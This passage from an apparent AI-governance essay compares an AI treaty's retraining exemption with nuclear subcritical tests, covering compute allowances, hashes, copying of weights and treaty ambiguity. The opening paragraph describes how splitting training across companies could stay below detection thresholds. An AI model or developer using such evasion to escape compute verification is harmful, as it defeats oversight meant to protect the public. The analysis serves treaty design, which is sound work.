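
If the contractor had split the work among eight companies, each would have seen only about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months, and they warn that small-scale use could go undetected within the error of power sensors. An evaluation that only prompted the model would be even harder to detect. At this scale, the exemption would rely mainly on cloud companies' records and on people willing to report a violation.

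### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Evidence of an experiment remains in plutonium debris for months, whether or not the host wants it to, but a model's parameters contain no comparable record of the compute used to produce them. Clause 5 has to take effect before the run begins, because if the developer keeps no logs, inspectors may have nothing to examine afterwards.

An even bigger difference between nuclear and AI testing is that models can be copied. Inspectors could match vessels to recorded explosions, but they cannot count the copies of a file. A matching hash proves that the developer has the declared model, but someone may still have kept another version.

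States run nuclear test sites, but companies do most of the work on frontier AI, so a treaty would need national laws to bind them. The United States passed such a law in 1998 to make its companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies would also worry that observers might pass their methods to foreign competitors. A government can choose to risk leaks of its own warhead data, but here it would be risking information that belongs to private companies.

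A subcritical experiment can take more than five years to prepare, while a retrained model can reach customers within weeks. If reviews took place every six months, a large gain might be discovered only after the model was in wide use. Runs that use a large share of the allowance should therefore trigger a review before the model is released.

Finally, a fine-tuning test can leave behind a more capable model, whereas a subcritical experiment destroys its plutonium and leaves only data. The AI exemption therefore has to control what a test produces as well as the test itself. AI inspectors do have one advantage over nuclear inspectors because they can repeat part of a training run, while a subcritical experiment cannot be repeated with the same plutonium.

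### Whether ambiguity would work better

A negotiator familiar with the history of the test ban might object that clauses this precise would prevent any agreement. All five nuclear powers were able to sign the treaty because it did not define an explosion. AI terms would be harder to settle, since "training" and "descendant" might change meaning within a year, and developers would look for methods just outside each definition. On this view, governments should ban the dangerous activity in general language and leave the details to later practice.

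Ambiguity saved time in 1996, but it achieved less than the objection implies. The five powers had already dropped their competing thresholds and publicly accepted zero, so the vague wording had to cover only a much smaller disagreement. Even this limited ambiguity has caused problems. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that a good arms control standard should serve the treaty's purpose and allow practical verification, and that the zero-yield standard arguably does neither.

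Ambiguity would also do more damage in an AI treaty than in the nuclear test ban. The National Research Council saw no significant advantage in the disputed nuclear experiments, but the disputed AI work would include retraining that could make a model much more capable. Under the same general wording, one government could continue most of the work that another had stopped.

Precise rules also need not go into the treaty itself. Scher and colleagues expect annexes to hold many of the details, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection procedures to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. If governments could not agree on the annex in time, they could begin by exempting only work that leaves parameters unchanged or restores an earlier checkpoint, plus a temporary retraining allowance of 10²² FLOP per model, a tenth of the full allowance.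 That would permit some urgent safety repairs, and developers who wanted more would have a reason to press their governments to finish the annex.
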